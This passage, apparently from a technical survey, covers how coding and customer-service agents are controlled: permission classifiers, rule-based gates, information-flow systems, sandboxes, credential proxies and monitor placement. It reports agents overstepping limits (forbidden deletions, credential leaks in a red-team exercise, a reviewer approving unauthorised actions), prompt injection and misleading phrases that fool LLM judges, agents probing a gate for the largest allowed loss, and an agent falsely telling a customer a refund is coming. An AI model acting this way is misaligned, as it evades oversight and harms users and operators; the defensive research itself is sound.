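A later study, *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), casts some doubt on the benchmark. It ran AmPermBench on newer versions of Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The three agents proposed 143 forbidden actions that went to review. For 132 of them, the rule forbidding the action appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool output.

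In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, without saying whose files. According to the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own. A careful colleague might guess this or ask, but the classifier lacks the information to determine this.

A classifier that blocks whenever it is unsure would also block permitted deletions, because the request is just as vague about the files that the agent may delete as about those it may not. Anthropic's instructions come close to this policy, since they treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised. Yang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between how often the checkers blocked forbidden actions and permitted ones.

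They then added a sentence to each request that stated its limits, such as which owner's files the agent could delete, and submitted the same actions again:

| | Forbidden actions missed, original request | Forbidden actions missed, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | Permitted actions blocked, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
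| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both error rates fell for all three products, which is unusual, because changes to a classifier normally lower one and raise the other. The exact figures for Claude Code are uncertain because there were only 24 forbidden actions, and the classifier missed 13, 10 and 16 of them on three separate passes with the original requests. But stating the limits reduced the misses to two, well below that range.

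A stronger model did not make up for an unclear request. When Yang and colleagues gave the checkers in Codex and Qwen Code a stronger model, both missed slightly more forbidden actions. Claude Code missed only one of 24 with Claude Opus 5.5, but that was because the model refused to answer at the second stage every time, and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

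Yang and colleagues also ran nine models through the same checking procedure with and without tool results. When the request was vague, including the results did not help overall. When the request stated its limits, including them reduced misses from 9% to 2%. Misses fell most for cancelling jobs, from 60% to 4%, because the command contained only a job's number and the owner's name was in an earlier result. The researchers did not put injected text in the results, so they did not measure the danger of including them.

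Codex's reviewer made a different kind of mistake from the ones Anthropic found. It approved some actions despite detecting that the user had not given permission for them. In one run with the limits stated, it rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorised but only medium in risk, and approved 16 of them. Its explanations mostly mentioned that the action was small or reversible.

Clearer rules can help on the company's side as well as the user's. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested models on 2,643 artificial tool calls, using 28 rules about what to block. When the rules included examples and counterexamples, all 23 models compared caught a larger share of violations, and 21 had fewer false positives. One model went from catching 89.3% of violations to 98.2%, while the share of harmless actions it interrupted fell from 30.6% to 4.8%. That model cost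 $0.46 per thousand checks, or about two cents for a task with 50 checks. Beno works for Agent Approve, a company in this business, and artificial calls may be easier to judge than real ones.

Stating the limits helped the agents even more than it helped the checkers. When Yang and colleagues reran the tasks from the beginning with the extra sentence, none of the agents proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. But the researchers had taken the sentence from the answer key, so it was always correct and complete. Real users often don't know in advance what an agent will find, and may not think to mention that some files belong to a colleague.

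Yang and colleagues recommend that an agent ask when it is unsure, but they did not measure how often this would interrupt people. According to its documentation, auto mode currently nudges the agent to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions call for them.

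## Fixed rules for tool calls

Action classifiers made far fewer mistakes once someone had stated the limits of a request. If those limits are precise enough, ordinary code can check them without a model's judgment. A rule-based guardrail is a fixed condition of this kind that a tool call must meet. It gives the same result for the same facts, however persuasive the customer or the agent has been.

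A rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. The trigger is the event that starts the check, such as a proposed refund. The condition is what the code tests. The response is what the software does when a call fails the test: block the call, log it and let it through, redirect the agent to a different action, or ask a person.

### A rule for refunds

Suppose the shop has raised its agent's limit from $100 to $200. It wants the agent to refund an order only once, and only after authenticating the customer.

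```
trigger:    the agent proposes process_refund(order, amount)
condition:  verify_identity has succeeded in this conversation
            and the order belongs to the customer it identified
            and 0 < amount <= 200
            and the shop has no earlier refund for this order
response:   if any part fails, block the call and return the reason
```

The second line of the condition is easy to forget, but without it a customer could verify her own identity and then collect a refund on a stranger's order.

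In the permitted sequence, the agent verifies the customer and refunds $80 for the grinder. A forbidden sequence might go like this:

| Step | Proposed call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund $80 for the grinder | Blocked, no identity check yet |
| 2 | Verify the customer's identity | Allowed, and the check succeeds |
| 3 | Refund $640 for the espresso machine | Blocked, over $200 |
| 4 | Refund $80 for the grinder | Allowed |
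| 5 | Refund $80 for the grinder | Blocked, already refunded |

The same $80 call gets a different result in steps 1, 4 and 5 because the code keeps a record of earlier steps. The once-per-order condition also stops the agent from getting around the dollar limit by splitting a $640 refund into four refunds of $160.

The mistaken refund for a $70 kettle would still go through, because it meets every condition. The code could catch this mistake only if it received the order that the complaint is about as an input. The shop could provide this by having customers pick the order from a list before they start typing.

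### Rules on single calls

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduced a small language for writing rules in this three-part form. In its example, a user tells an agent to send $100 to Bob. The trigger is a transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a verified family member, and the response is to ask the user. A rule can also stop the task, run a preset action, or have the model reconsider, though the last option returns the decision to a model.

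AgentSpec evaluates the condition before the action runs and applies the response whenever the condition is true. Whether this prevents harm depends on the condition, which someone has to write as a short program. For example, a rule that stops a household robot from pouring water on a laptop relies on a list of objects that can safely get wet. If someone adds the wrong object to the list, the rule will let the robot pour water on it every time.

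In tests with a simulated robot, the unguarded agent carried out hazardous instructions in nine of ten categories, in up to 79% of tasks. With the rules, it carried out none, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Wang and colleagues had descriptions of the risks when they wrote the rules, so the result doesn't show how many hazards a developer would have anticipated. In another test, OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for a coding agent after seeing a tenth of the cases, and those rules caught 87% of the risky code in the rest.

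*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) is stricter by default and blocks any call that no rule allows. A Progent policy is a list of "allow" and "forbid" rules about a tool's name and arguments, and the "forbid" rules take priority. For example, one rule might allow a Slack message only if the recipient is Alice.

The right permissions depend on the task, so a language model drafts the policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. This creates an opening for prompt injection, because text in an email could lead the model to propose a looser policy. Progent therefore checks each change with a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

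A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The new policy needs approval if it allows anything the old one didn't, so the agent's permissions can only shrink between approvals.

That guarantee assumes that the user is honest, the first policy fits the request, and whoever approves changes does so correctly. It covers only the calls that pass through Progent. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that the guarantee is only as good as the policies, and that people make errors when they write them by hand. Progent also can't prevent harm from actions its policies allow. If an agent may book any hotel, planted text can still steer it to a worse one. Shi and colleagues excluded two such attacks from their tests.

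Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks with planted prompt injections. The agent completed about as many tasks as before. It ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. Attacks succeeded less often on newer models even without Progent, and Progent reduced those rates too.

In this test, the software automatically approved every proposed change, to imitate a careless user. This makes the test harder but also removes the guarantee, so the 1.0% mostly reflects how well the model drafted the policies. With a person reviewing the changes, no attack succeeded. Shi and colleagues assumed that this person was alert to security, which is optimistic given how rarely Anthropic's paid testers refused a dangerous command. However, only 6% of the changes needed approval, so a reviewer would have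 fewer decisions to make.

### Rules on the order of calls

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a system that enforces rules about which actions must come before or after others. One rule, close to the shop's, is that before the agent opens an order, it must have successfully looked up the customer, and that customer must own the order. Another requires refunds to go to the original payment method or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this policy in its prompt but still tried to refund a credit card purchase to a PayPal account.

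Agent-C keeps a record of every call and its result, along with relevant facts from the shop's database. When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the record and translates everything into logic. If τ stands for the record, including the new call, and Ψ for the rules, a solver checks whether

τ ∧ Ψ

can be true. This amounts to asking whether the agent could still finish the task without breaking a rule. If it couldn't, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.

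Kamath and colleagues prove that if the agent has followed the rules so far, any call Agent-C allows will also follow them. The proof assumes that the database facts are correct and that nothing else changes the data between the check and the call. The second assumption could easily fail in a busy shop. If an employee refunds the grinder just after Agent-C has checked the order, the customer could get $160. To rule this out, the payment system would have to check the order and pay the refund in a single operation.

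The proof is also weaker for rules about what must happen later. Suppose an agent has to close every file it opens. Agent-C lets the agent open a file because the agent could still close it. If the model then stops working, Agent-C records that the run ended in an error but can't make the model close the file.

Kamath and colleagues used simulated customer-service tasks to measure the cost:

| Model and setting | Completed within the rules, no guardrail | Completed within the rules, Agent-C |
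|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, shop | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5, shop | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, airline | 38.0% | 42.8% |

These figures count a task as successful only if the agent also followed the policy. An unguarded agent that satisfied the customer by breaking a rule gets no credit, so the figures make Agent-C look better than a count of satisfied customers would. Agent-C also made tasks slower, raising the average time with Qwen3-32B from 333 seconds to 480.

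### Limits on where data may flow

Suppose a shop employee asks an agent to summarise the week's complaints and email the summary to her manager. One complaint contains hidden instructions to send the shop's customer list to an outsider. A rule could fix the recipient in advance, but this doesn't work if the agent has to find the address in a document. The shop would then need a rule about where the address came from.

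CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) enforces rules of this kind. It develops an idea of Willison's that *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) calls the dual-LLM pattern. One model reads the untrusted data but has no tools. A second model can use tools but refers to the data only by name, so it can pass the data along without reading it.

CaMeL makes its plan from the user's request alone. Here the plan would be to fetch the complaints, summarise them and email the summary to the manager. A separate program, called an interpreter, runs the plan. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), the interpreter tracks which values depend on which others and checks the policy at each tool call. *SPA* (2026) explains that each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it. The shop could therefore require every recipient's address to come from the staff directory.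 The hidden instructions might still spoil the summary, but they couldn't add a step to the plan or change who receives the email.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a related Microsoft system with simpler labels. FIDES marks data as secret or public, and as trusted or untrusted. Anything made from several pieces of data takes the strictest label among them. Once the agent has read an untrusted email, FIDES treats the agent's next proposed actions as untrusted and can block it from sending a message. To avoid such blocks, FIDES hides untrusted text from the agent where it can, and uses a model without tools to extract answers from that text in a fixed format.

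With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. Hiding the text led the agent to complete 6.3% fewer tasks than a basic agent when policy checks were off for both. With policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent using GPT-4o, and 16% more using o1, because it ran into fewer refusals. Shi and colleagues, who have a rival system, say that CaMeL also reduces the number of tasks completed and requires developers to rebuild the agent.

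Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages are trustworthy. That assumption is reasonable for the employee but not for the shop's customers, some of whom want money they aren't owed. An agent that serves the public would have to treat the customer's message as untrusted and take its plan from the shop.

If labels can only get stricter, nearly everything the agent handles may count as secret after enough steps, and the policy then blocks harmless work. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) called this label creep in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* and simulated it in teams of up to 20 agents, without a language model. Spreading the work over more agents helped, as did giving all the sensitive tools to a few of them, but neither could prevent label creep completely. Somebody therefore has to decide when a label can be relaxed, and that decision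 can be wrong.

*APPA* (2026) offers one way to recover. The agent reads untrusted data in a temporary branch that can pass back only an answer in a fixed format. In the paper's tests, agents completed between 64.2% and 91% of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 guarded runs.

### How much of a policy the rules can cover

Hong and colleagues went through the policies of three agent benchmarks sentence by sentence to find out how many requirements fixed rules could enforce. They set aside sentences that only gave information or had nothing to do with the agent's behaviour.

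| Policy | Requirements | Enforceable by fixed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| In-car voice assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Medical records assistant | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| Total | 126 | 93 (74%) |

Simple measures were enough for 88 of the 93, mostly checks on a call's arguments, like the shop's $200 limit. The other five needed rules about order or data flow, so most companies with policies like these could start without a system as elaborate as Agent-C or CaMeL.

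The other 33 requirements fell into four groups. Some concerned the agent's tone, and some prohibited making things up. Others set a procedure for the conversation, such as asking for the customer's details before the trip details. The rest required common sense, such as judging whether a customer had explicitly asked for compensation.

The 74% is probably too high for agents in general. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks and found only five with general rules precise enough to verify, all for agents with a narrow job. They took two of their three policies from those five benchmarks and had language models generate the third, a medical policy. Coding agents do a much wider range of work. Yan found built-in controls for only a small share of the security rules in these agents' instruction files, though teams can also build their own controls.

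Writing fixed rules for tool calls can take subject expertise as well as programming. Hong and colleagues left out ten of the medical rules because they lacked the expertise to write them, such as knowing the right dosage units for each drug.

Agents completed at least as many tasks with the rules as without them. With GPT-5, completion rose from 59% to 72% for the in-car assistant and from 59% to 67% for medical records. For the airline it rose from 68% to 70%, which could easily be chance with 50 tasks. Hong and colleagues suggest that agents do better because a blocked call returns an explanation, which lets the agent correct itself. AgentSpec's robot may have completed fewer safe tasks because at least some of its rules stopped the task outright instead of giving the robot a chance to correct itself.

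### What a gate cannot enforce

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies gates, which decide whether to allow each action before it runs. He proves that a gate given perfectly accurate facts can enforce a policy only if every violation happens at some definite step and the gate can store enough information to detect that step. The refund rule meets both requirements. Ray then examines four ways agents make enforcement harder.

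Some effects are irreversible. Suppose the shop wants every refund to be followed by a confirmation email. The gate has to allow or block the refund before the email is due. If it allows the refund and the email never comes, it can't take the money back. If it blocks the refund, it also blocks agents that would have sent the email. The shop can get most of what it wants by blocking each new refund until the agent has sent the confirmation email for the last one. Or it could build a single tool that issues the refund and sends the email.

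The shop can receive an unlimited number of orders, and the gate needs a separate record for each. This is manageable when the records only count upwards, as with "once per order" or a daily spending cap. For a restricted class of such rules, Ray shows that a program can work out in advance whether a set of rules would ever block anything, which is a useful check for mistakes. If the rules can use two counters that go down as well as up, no program can do this in every case, although the gate can still apply the rules one call at a time.

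A fixed rule may rely on facts supplied by a fallible judge. For example, a rule against emailing personal information needs something to recognise personal information. Ray tested 23 models on 132 short instructions, 35 of which were attacks, and used a standard statistical method to set each model's threshold. When he aimed to miss at most 10% of attacks, one of the better models had to block 78% of the harmless instructions. When he aimed for 5%, every model had to block everything. The 5% result reveals little about the models, because each threshold was based on only 17 or 18 attacks, and the method needs at least 19 to guarantee that limit even for a perfect judge.

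Finally, untrusted content can affect both what the agent proposes and how a judge rates it. When Ray added a short misleading phrase to the text that the judges read, 8 of the 11 judges missed 20 to 60 percentage points more attacks. The same phrase would have no effect on a check that an amount is at most $200, but it could still lead the agent to propose a bad $150 refund that passes the check.

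### Refunds for reasonable complaints

Suppose the shop's manager also wants to allow refunds only if the complaint is reasonable. Code can't test this directly. The shop could ask a model or a member of staff to decide, and the condition would then be as reliable as their judgement, as with the classifiers described earlier.

The shop could instead replace "reasonable" with conditions that code can check: the order arrived within the last 30 days, the customer has attached a photo, and she has had no more than two refunds this year. Hong and colleagues similarly tighten a rule against offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Their more precise version blocks compensation until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation".

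Code can enforce such a rule because the rule differs slightly from the original policy. An honest customer whose grinder breaks on day 31 is refused, while a dishonest one can send a picture of somebody else's broken grinder, since the code can check that there is a photo but not whose grinder it shows. The shop might do better to refund automatically when all three conditions hold and send every other request to staff, so that the honest customer has to wait but isn't refused.

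The shop can also keep the original rule when a model decides which complaints are reasonable. If a customer fools the model, the fixed limits still cap the loss at $200 per order.

### After a blocked call

When the gate blocks the $640 refund, it returns the reason, which is that the amount is over $200. The agent might reasonably then request a $200 refund for the same espresso machine. The customer is authenticated, the order is hers and nobody has refunded it before, so the gate allows the call. The refund follows the rule, but the shop has still paid $200 for a machine that works. Explaining why a call was blocked helps an agent complete legitimate tasks, but it can also help the agent find the largest mistake the gate will allow.

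Ray shows why tests without a gate can't predict how an agent will respond to being blocked. Two agents might behave identically until something blocks them, after which one gives up and the other tries a different violation. The developer has to test an agent with the gate in place to find out which it will do.

He did this with gates that used small language models as judges, running an agent through 949 tasks with planted attacks under each condition:

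| | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | None | 45 | 25.4% |
| Lighter gate | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
| Stricter gate | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

In a separate comparison on 389 tasks, the stricter gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only with it. The lighter gate prevented 29, and 22 others succeeded only with it. Ray takes the new attacks as proof that blocking changes what the agent does next. Some of them may be due to chance, since agents often behave differently when they repeat a task. The lighter gate's apparent benefit, seven fewer successful attacks overall, is small enough that it could also be due to chance.

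After blocking a refund for being too large, the software could lock the order until a member of staff has looked at it, which would close the gap in the espresso machine example. The software should also check the agent's last message, because an agent that has just failed to refund $640 may still tell the customer that the money is on its way.

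## Sandboxes, limited credentials and the placement of controls

Classifiers and fixed rules judge what an agent proposes to do. A sandbox or a narrow credential limits what the agent can do regardless of what it proposes, so nobody has to predict the particular mistake. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* calls the first approach supervision and the second containment, and uses "blast radius" for the most damage an agent could do. In the earlier cost formula, containment mainly reduces L, the size of the loss, while the agent goes wrong just as often.

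### Limits on one coding task

Suppose a developer at the shop asks a coding agent to fix a bug that makes some refunds a cent too small. The agent should edit the refund code, run the tests and upload the fix to its own branch, where a colleague will review it.

The agent runs on the developer's laptop. Ableidinger (2026) points out in *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI* that such an agent typically inherits whatever its user can reach, including files, the network and credentials. Here that includes the password to the customer database and a token that can publish the shop's website, neither of which the agent needs to fix the bug.

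| Limit | Damage it reduces | Useful work it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Write only inside the project folder | The agent can't delete the developer's other files | Installing a missing test tool elsewhere on the laptop |
| Connect only to approved sites | The agent can't send customer data to an unknown server | Reading the payment company's manual on a new site |
| A credential for one branch that expires in an hour | The agent can't overwrite the main code or publish the website | Fixing the same bug in a second project |
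| A $20 spending cap | An agent stuck in a loop can't run up a large bill overnight | Finishing the job if the bug turns out to be hard |
| A copy of the project made beforehand | The developer can restore deleted code | None, though restoring the copy discards later work |

### Files and the network

Claude Code has a built-in sandbox for shell commands, and the operating system enforces its limits on each command and any program the command starts. According to Anthropic's documentation, the sandbox is off until the user turns it on. Sandboxed commands can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. All their connections go through a proxy, a separate program that checks each destination against a list of approved sites. The list starts empty, and a command that needs a new site usually has to wait for approval.

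The default limits on reading are much looser. Sandboxed commands can read most of the computer, including files that hold credentials, unless the user blocks those files. The sandbox would stop the agent from deleting the developer's photos but not from reading the database password.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that a sandbox needs both file and network limits. Without network limits, an agent that reads a secret can send it to someone. If only the network is limited, the agent could still get network access by changing files that other programs rely on.

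The sandbox also reduces the need for permission prompts, because a command that can only affect the project folder is less dangerous to run without review. In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox cut prompts by 84%.

Docker, which many developers use to run a test copy of a system, doesn't work in the sandbox, and most database programs can't connect from inside it. If the shop's tests need Docker, the developer has to let those commands run outside the sandbox with full access or go without the tests. The agent can also ask to retry a failed command outside the sandbox, and the user or auto mode's classifier then decides whether to allow it. Administrators can switch this option off. They can also prevent Claude Code from starting if the sandbox is unavailable. By default, it runs without one.

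Codex is stricter about the network. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says commands have no network access by default and can usually write only to the project. Within the project, its saved history is read-only, which protects the record the developer would need to undo the agent's edits.

A list of approved sites limits where an agent can send data, but a single site may offer many services. Anthropic learned this when an outsider reported that data could leave Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work, through a service the product had to reach, even though the sandbox was working as designed. Anthropic now describes approving a site as permitting every action the agent can take there, and it added a check on whose credentials each request carries.

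Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands, and other tools follow separate permission rules. For unattended work, Anthropic recommends running the whole agent in a container or a virtual machine. A virtual machine isolates the agent most strongly because it runs its own copy of the operating system, but it can also hide the agent from security teams. Companies that evaluated Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine, and Anthropic could offer them only logs to review afterwards.

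### Narrow credentials

In security engineering, least privilege means giving a program only the access its task requires. PocketOS's web-domain token broke this principle because it could also delete data.

The cloud version of Claude Code applies this principle to code uploads. The real token for GitHub, the site that stores the code, stays outside the sandbox:

1. The agent's upload command presents a limited credential to a proxy.
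2. The proxy verifies the credential and checks that the upload is going to the permitted branch.
3. The proxy attaches the real token and forwards the upload to GitHub.

If the limited credential leaks, whoever has it can't use it to overwrite the shop's main code. The agent can still upload a bad fix to its own branch, so the colleague's review still matters.

Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it installs software, then removes them before the agent starts work. The agent therefore can't leak them, but any test that needs a secret will fail. Claude Code can instead give commands a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real credential only in requests to approved sites. The shop's agent could then use the payment company's test service without holding the key.

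Hiding a credential this way prevents theft but not misuse. If PocketOS had hidden its token behind a placeholder and approved Railway's site, the proxy would have supplied the real token and the deletion would still have gone through. A short expiry time wouldn't have helped either, because the deletion took nine seconds.

Containment matters most when the harmful instruction seems to come from the user. In an exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a task containing a harmful step, and the agent sent out stored credentials in 24 of 25 runs. A check on what the user had authorised would have found nothing wrong. Keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach or blocking the outgoing connection would have prevented the leak regardless of who gave the instruction.

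### Caps and ways to undo

Resource caps are useful against agents that get stuck. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) reports capping its agents' temporary storage at 8 GB in one folder and 2 GB in another after the smallest model went into a loop and filled the disk.

A cap on model fees doesn't limit what the agent spends through its tools. If the shop's agent can rent cloud computers, the shop needs a limit on the cloud account too. An agent that reaches its cap halfway through reorganising a database may leave it worse than before, so it is safer to reserve enough of the budget to finish or undo the current step.

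Making work reversible restricts the agent less than the other limits do. OpenAI advises developers to save versions of their code often so they can undo an agent's changes in small steps. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent design, notes that sandboxes can make it feasible to return a system to an earlier state. Cowork lets users share a folder with permission to read and write but not delete.

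The shop has to keep its backup somewhere the agent can't delete it, which PocketOS did not do. A backup can't recall an email or make a leaked password secret again, so the shop should limit the agent's ability to send email and access passwords beforehand.

### What the limits cost

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how much less agents get done under strict limits. They ran 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, three times each, under three conditions. In the first, the agents had full administrator rights and no restrictions. The second removed only the administrator rights. The third and strictest also limited the agents to connecting to approved sites and writing to a small set of folders.

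Under the strictest limits, every agent completed fewer tasks, with losses between 7.1 and 18.3 percentage points. Costs rose by between 16% and 167%. The agents with the smallest and largest increases in cost did as follows:

| Agent | Full access | No administrator rights | All limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex, tasks completed | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex, cost of all 89 tasks | $13.28 | $14.25 | $15.41 |
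| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build, tasks completed | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% |
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build, cost of all 89 tasks | $46.20 | $81.59 | $123.49 |

For both agents, removing administrator rights accounted for most or all of the drop in success. The file and network limits reduced success little further, but they made Grok considerably more expensive. Three runs per task are too few to measure differences of two or three points precisely.

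Seven of the 89 tasks were impossible under the strictest limits because they required something the limits forbade. These alone could lower the score by up to 7.9 points. In another 32 tasks, the benchmark's own solution stopped working, but Davidovich and colleagues found another that complied with the limits. The agents often failed to find such alternatives and either kept trying until time ran out or submitted something wrong.

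Nobody had told the agents about the limits, so they discovered them only through error messages. Codex describes its sandbox to the model, and a similar description might have prevented some of the wasted effort. The losses may also be smaller for the shop's bug fix, because several test tasks, such as setting up a web server, depended more on administrator rights.

### Where a control sits

A control can check only the actions that pass through it. In the test of auto mode on ambiguous requests, nearly half of the forbidden actions that were not blocked had never reached the classifier. A developer who reads only the classifier's log would not know about them.

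*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026), published in November, presents a tool for finding such gaps. It lists 15 action paths, the routes by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as a request to a remote tool or a program started on the same computer. It also identifies eight placements for controls. These range from no control at all to control in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which programs go through to reach files and the network. One placement between them is a gateway, a separate program that relays the agent's requests to its tools.

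For each placement, Toyoda and colleagues worked out which paths a control there would check. Four of the eight show the trade-off:

| Placement | Paths always checked, of 15 | What the control receives |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for remote tools only | 1 | Full content of each request |
| Gateway for all tool services | 3 | Full content of each request |
| The harness's own permission checks | 5 | Tool name, details of the call and the session's context |
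| Kernel | 13 | File names, network addresses and which program acted |

These counts leave out paths that a control checks only in some set-ups.

Suppose the shop's agent proposes to email a spreadsheet to an accountant. A gateway that relays the request receives the recipient's address and the attachment, so it can apply a rule about either. A kernel monitor records only that some program opened a file and connected to a mail server. Its records don't show whether the file contained the accountant's summary or the full customer list, and they also include activity from unrelated programs. But the monitor would still record the connection if the data bypassed the gateway.

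OpenAI (2026) describes a similar gap in its own use of Codex. Ordinary security logs show that a program started or a file changed, and the agent's logs help explain why.

Five of the 15 paths bypass every control placed above the kernel. Adding a gateway to the harness's checks therefore provides more information about some actions but covers none of those five paths. A kernel control complements the harness's checks better, because the harness checks the only path that a kernel control can never check.

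To test this analysis, guardscope compares a control's own records with what the kernel observed:

1. It sends the control an action that the control must refuse, to confirm that the control is working.
2. It replays a fixed set of 15 actions without a language model, so that every run is the same.
3. A separate sensor in the kernel records the effects.
4. The software matches the two sets of records. An effect with no matching decision means that the action bypassed the control. If the control's log lists an action as blocked but the kernel recorded its effect, the block failed.

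The harness and a gateway together checked seven of the 15 actions, and the other eight took effect unchecked. ActPlane, a real kernel control, checked seven of those eight but none of the tool calls that the harness and gateway had covered. Used together, the controls would have covered 14 of the 15 actions.

ActPlane's result shows that the kernel's 13 paths are an upper limit. A kernel control checks only the kinds of events its developers have connected it to.

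The 15 test actions used only four of the 15 paths, so the counts for the other 11 come from analysis alone. An action counts as "checked" if it reached the control, whether or not the control then made the right decision.

The shop should set its refund limit at the payment service, because every payment has to go through that service and it receives the exact amount. A coding agent can affect a computer in many more ways, so it makes sense to start with a sandbox around the whole agent and add checks on particular actions inside it.

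### When layers fail together

Developers often combine several controls in the hope that one will catch what another misses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". How much a layer adds depends on whether it fails on the same actions as the others.

Suppose a classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions and a second check misses 10%. If their failures are independent, the share that both miss is

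0.17 × 0.10 = 0.017, or 1.7%

Out of 100 dangerous actions, 17 would get past the classifier, and the second check would miss about 10% of those. But the 10 actions that the second check can't catch might all be among the 17. Then all 10 would get through, and the shop would be no safer than with the second check alone. The combined rate is really

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

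The last term would be 10% if the failures were independent and 59% (10 of 17) if they coincided completely. To measure it, a developer has to test the second check on the actions that the first one missed.

The difference between independent and correlated failures grows with the number of layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers a hypothetical set of ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together in one case in ten billion if their failures are independent, but in one case in ten if their failures coincide completely.

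Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap on 560 dangerous actions, using fixed rules from his AgentTrust tool and several language models as judges:

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a model | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two models | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

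Replacing the second model with the fixed rules cut the joint misses by about three-quarters, even though the rules were slightly worse on their own. The two models came from the same company, but Yang found no clear benefit from using models from different companies. Models probably find many of the same actions hard to judge. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a similar result, in which programs written by different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

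Improving one layer may not improve the layers combined. When Yang added rules about cloud services, the rule layer's miss rate fell by a fifth, but the new rules caught nothing that a group of three models had missed.

Yang's results do not prove that rules and models fail independently. Only seven actions got past both, and he did not test against an attacker searching for such actions. The rules' developers had also adjusted them using many of the test cases. The rules missed 53% of 87 dangerous actions from an area they weren't written for, so they would let through about half of whatever a model missed there.

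Controls can also fail together because of where they are placed. A fixed rule and a language model may check actions in very different ways, but if both run in the same gateway, neither will check an action that bypasses it.

Sandboxes and action checks work better together because they tend to fail for different reasons. Aravind (2026), in *AgentWall*, notes that a command can run inside a container and still be the wrong command. An action check might catch it, while the container limits the damage from commands that the check misses. This only works if both are on. In OpenAI's July tests, the other safeguards were off, so there was no backup when the sandbox failed.

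Extra layers also produce extra false alarms. If a classifier blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and the shop adds a second model that blocks 2%, together they could block up to 2.4%. If the second model misses most of what the classifier misses, the shop will get about six times as many interruptions and catch only a few more mistakes.

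## Monitoring whole tasks and releasing in stages

A check on single actions can pass every step of a task that nobody would have approved as a whole. Suppose a customer demands $640 for an espresso machine that works. The shop's fixed rule blocks the refund because it is over $200, so the agent tries to satisfy her in other ways:

| Step | Payment | Limit for that tool | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
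| 1 | Partial refund of $200 | $200 | $200 |
| 2 | Goodwill voucher for $200 | $200 | $400 |
| 3 | Price-match credit of $140 | $150 | $540 |
| 4 | Late-delivery compensation of $100 | $100 | $640 |

A staff member who saw only one of these payments might well approve it. A cap on the total paid to each customer would prevent the loss more cheaply than any model could, but someone has to think of the cap in advance, and an agent that works for days has time to find many gaps that nobody anticipated.

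In trajectory-level monitoring, a separate system reads an agent's steps as they accumulate and judges what they are leading to. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) suggests asking "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?" Auto mode's classifier also receives the agent's earlier tool calls, but it uses them to decide whether to allow the next call.

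### What a monitor reads and whom it alerts

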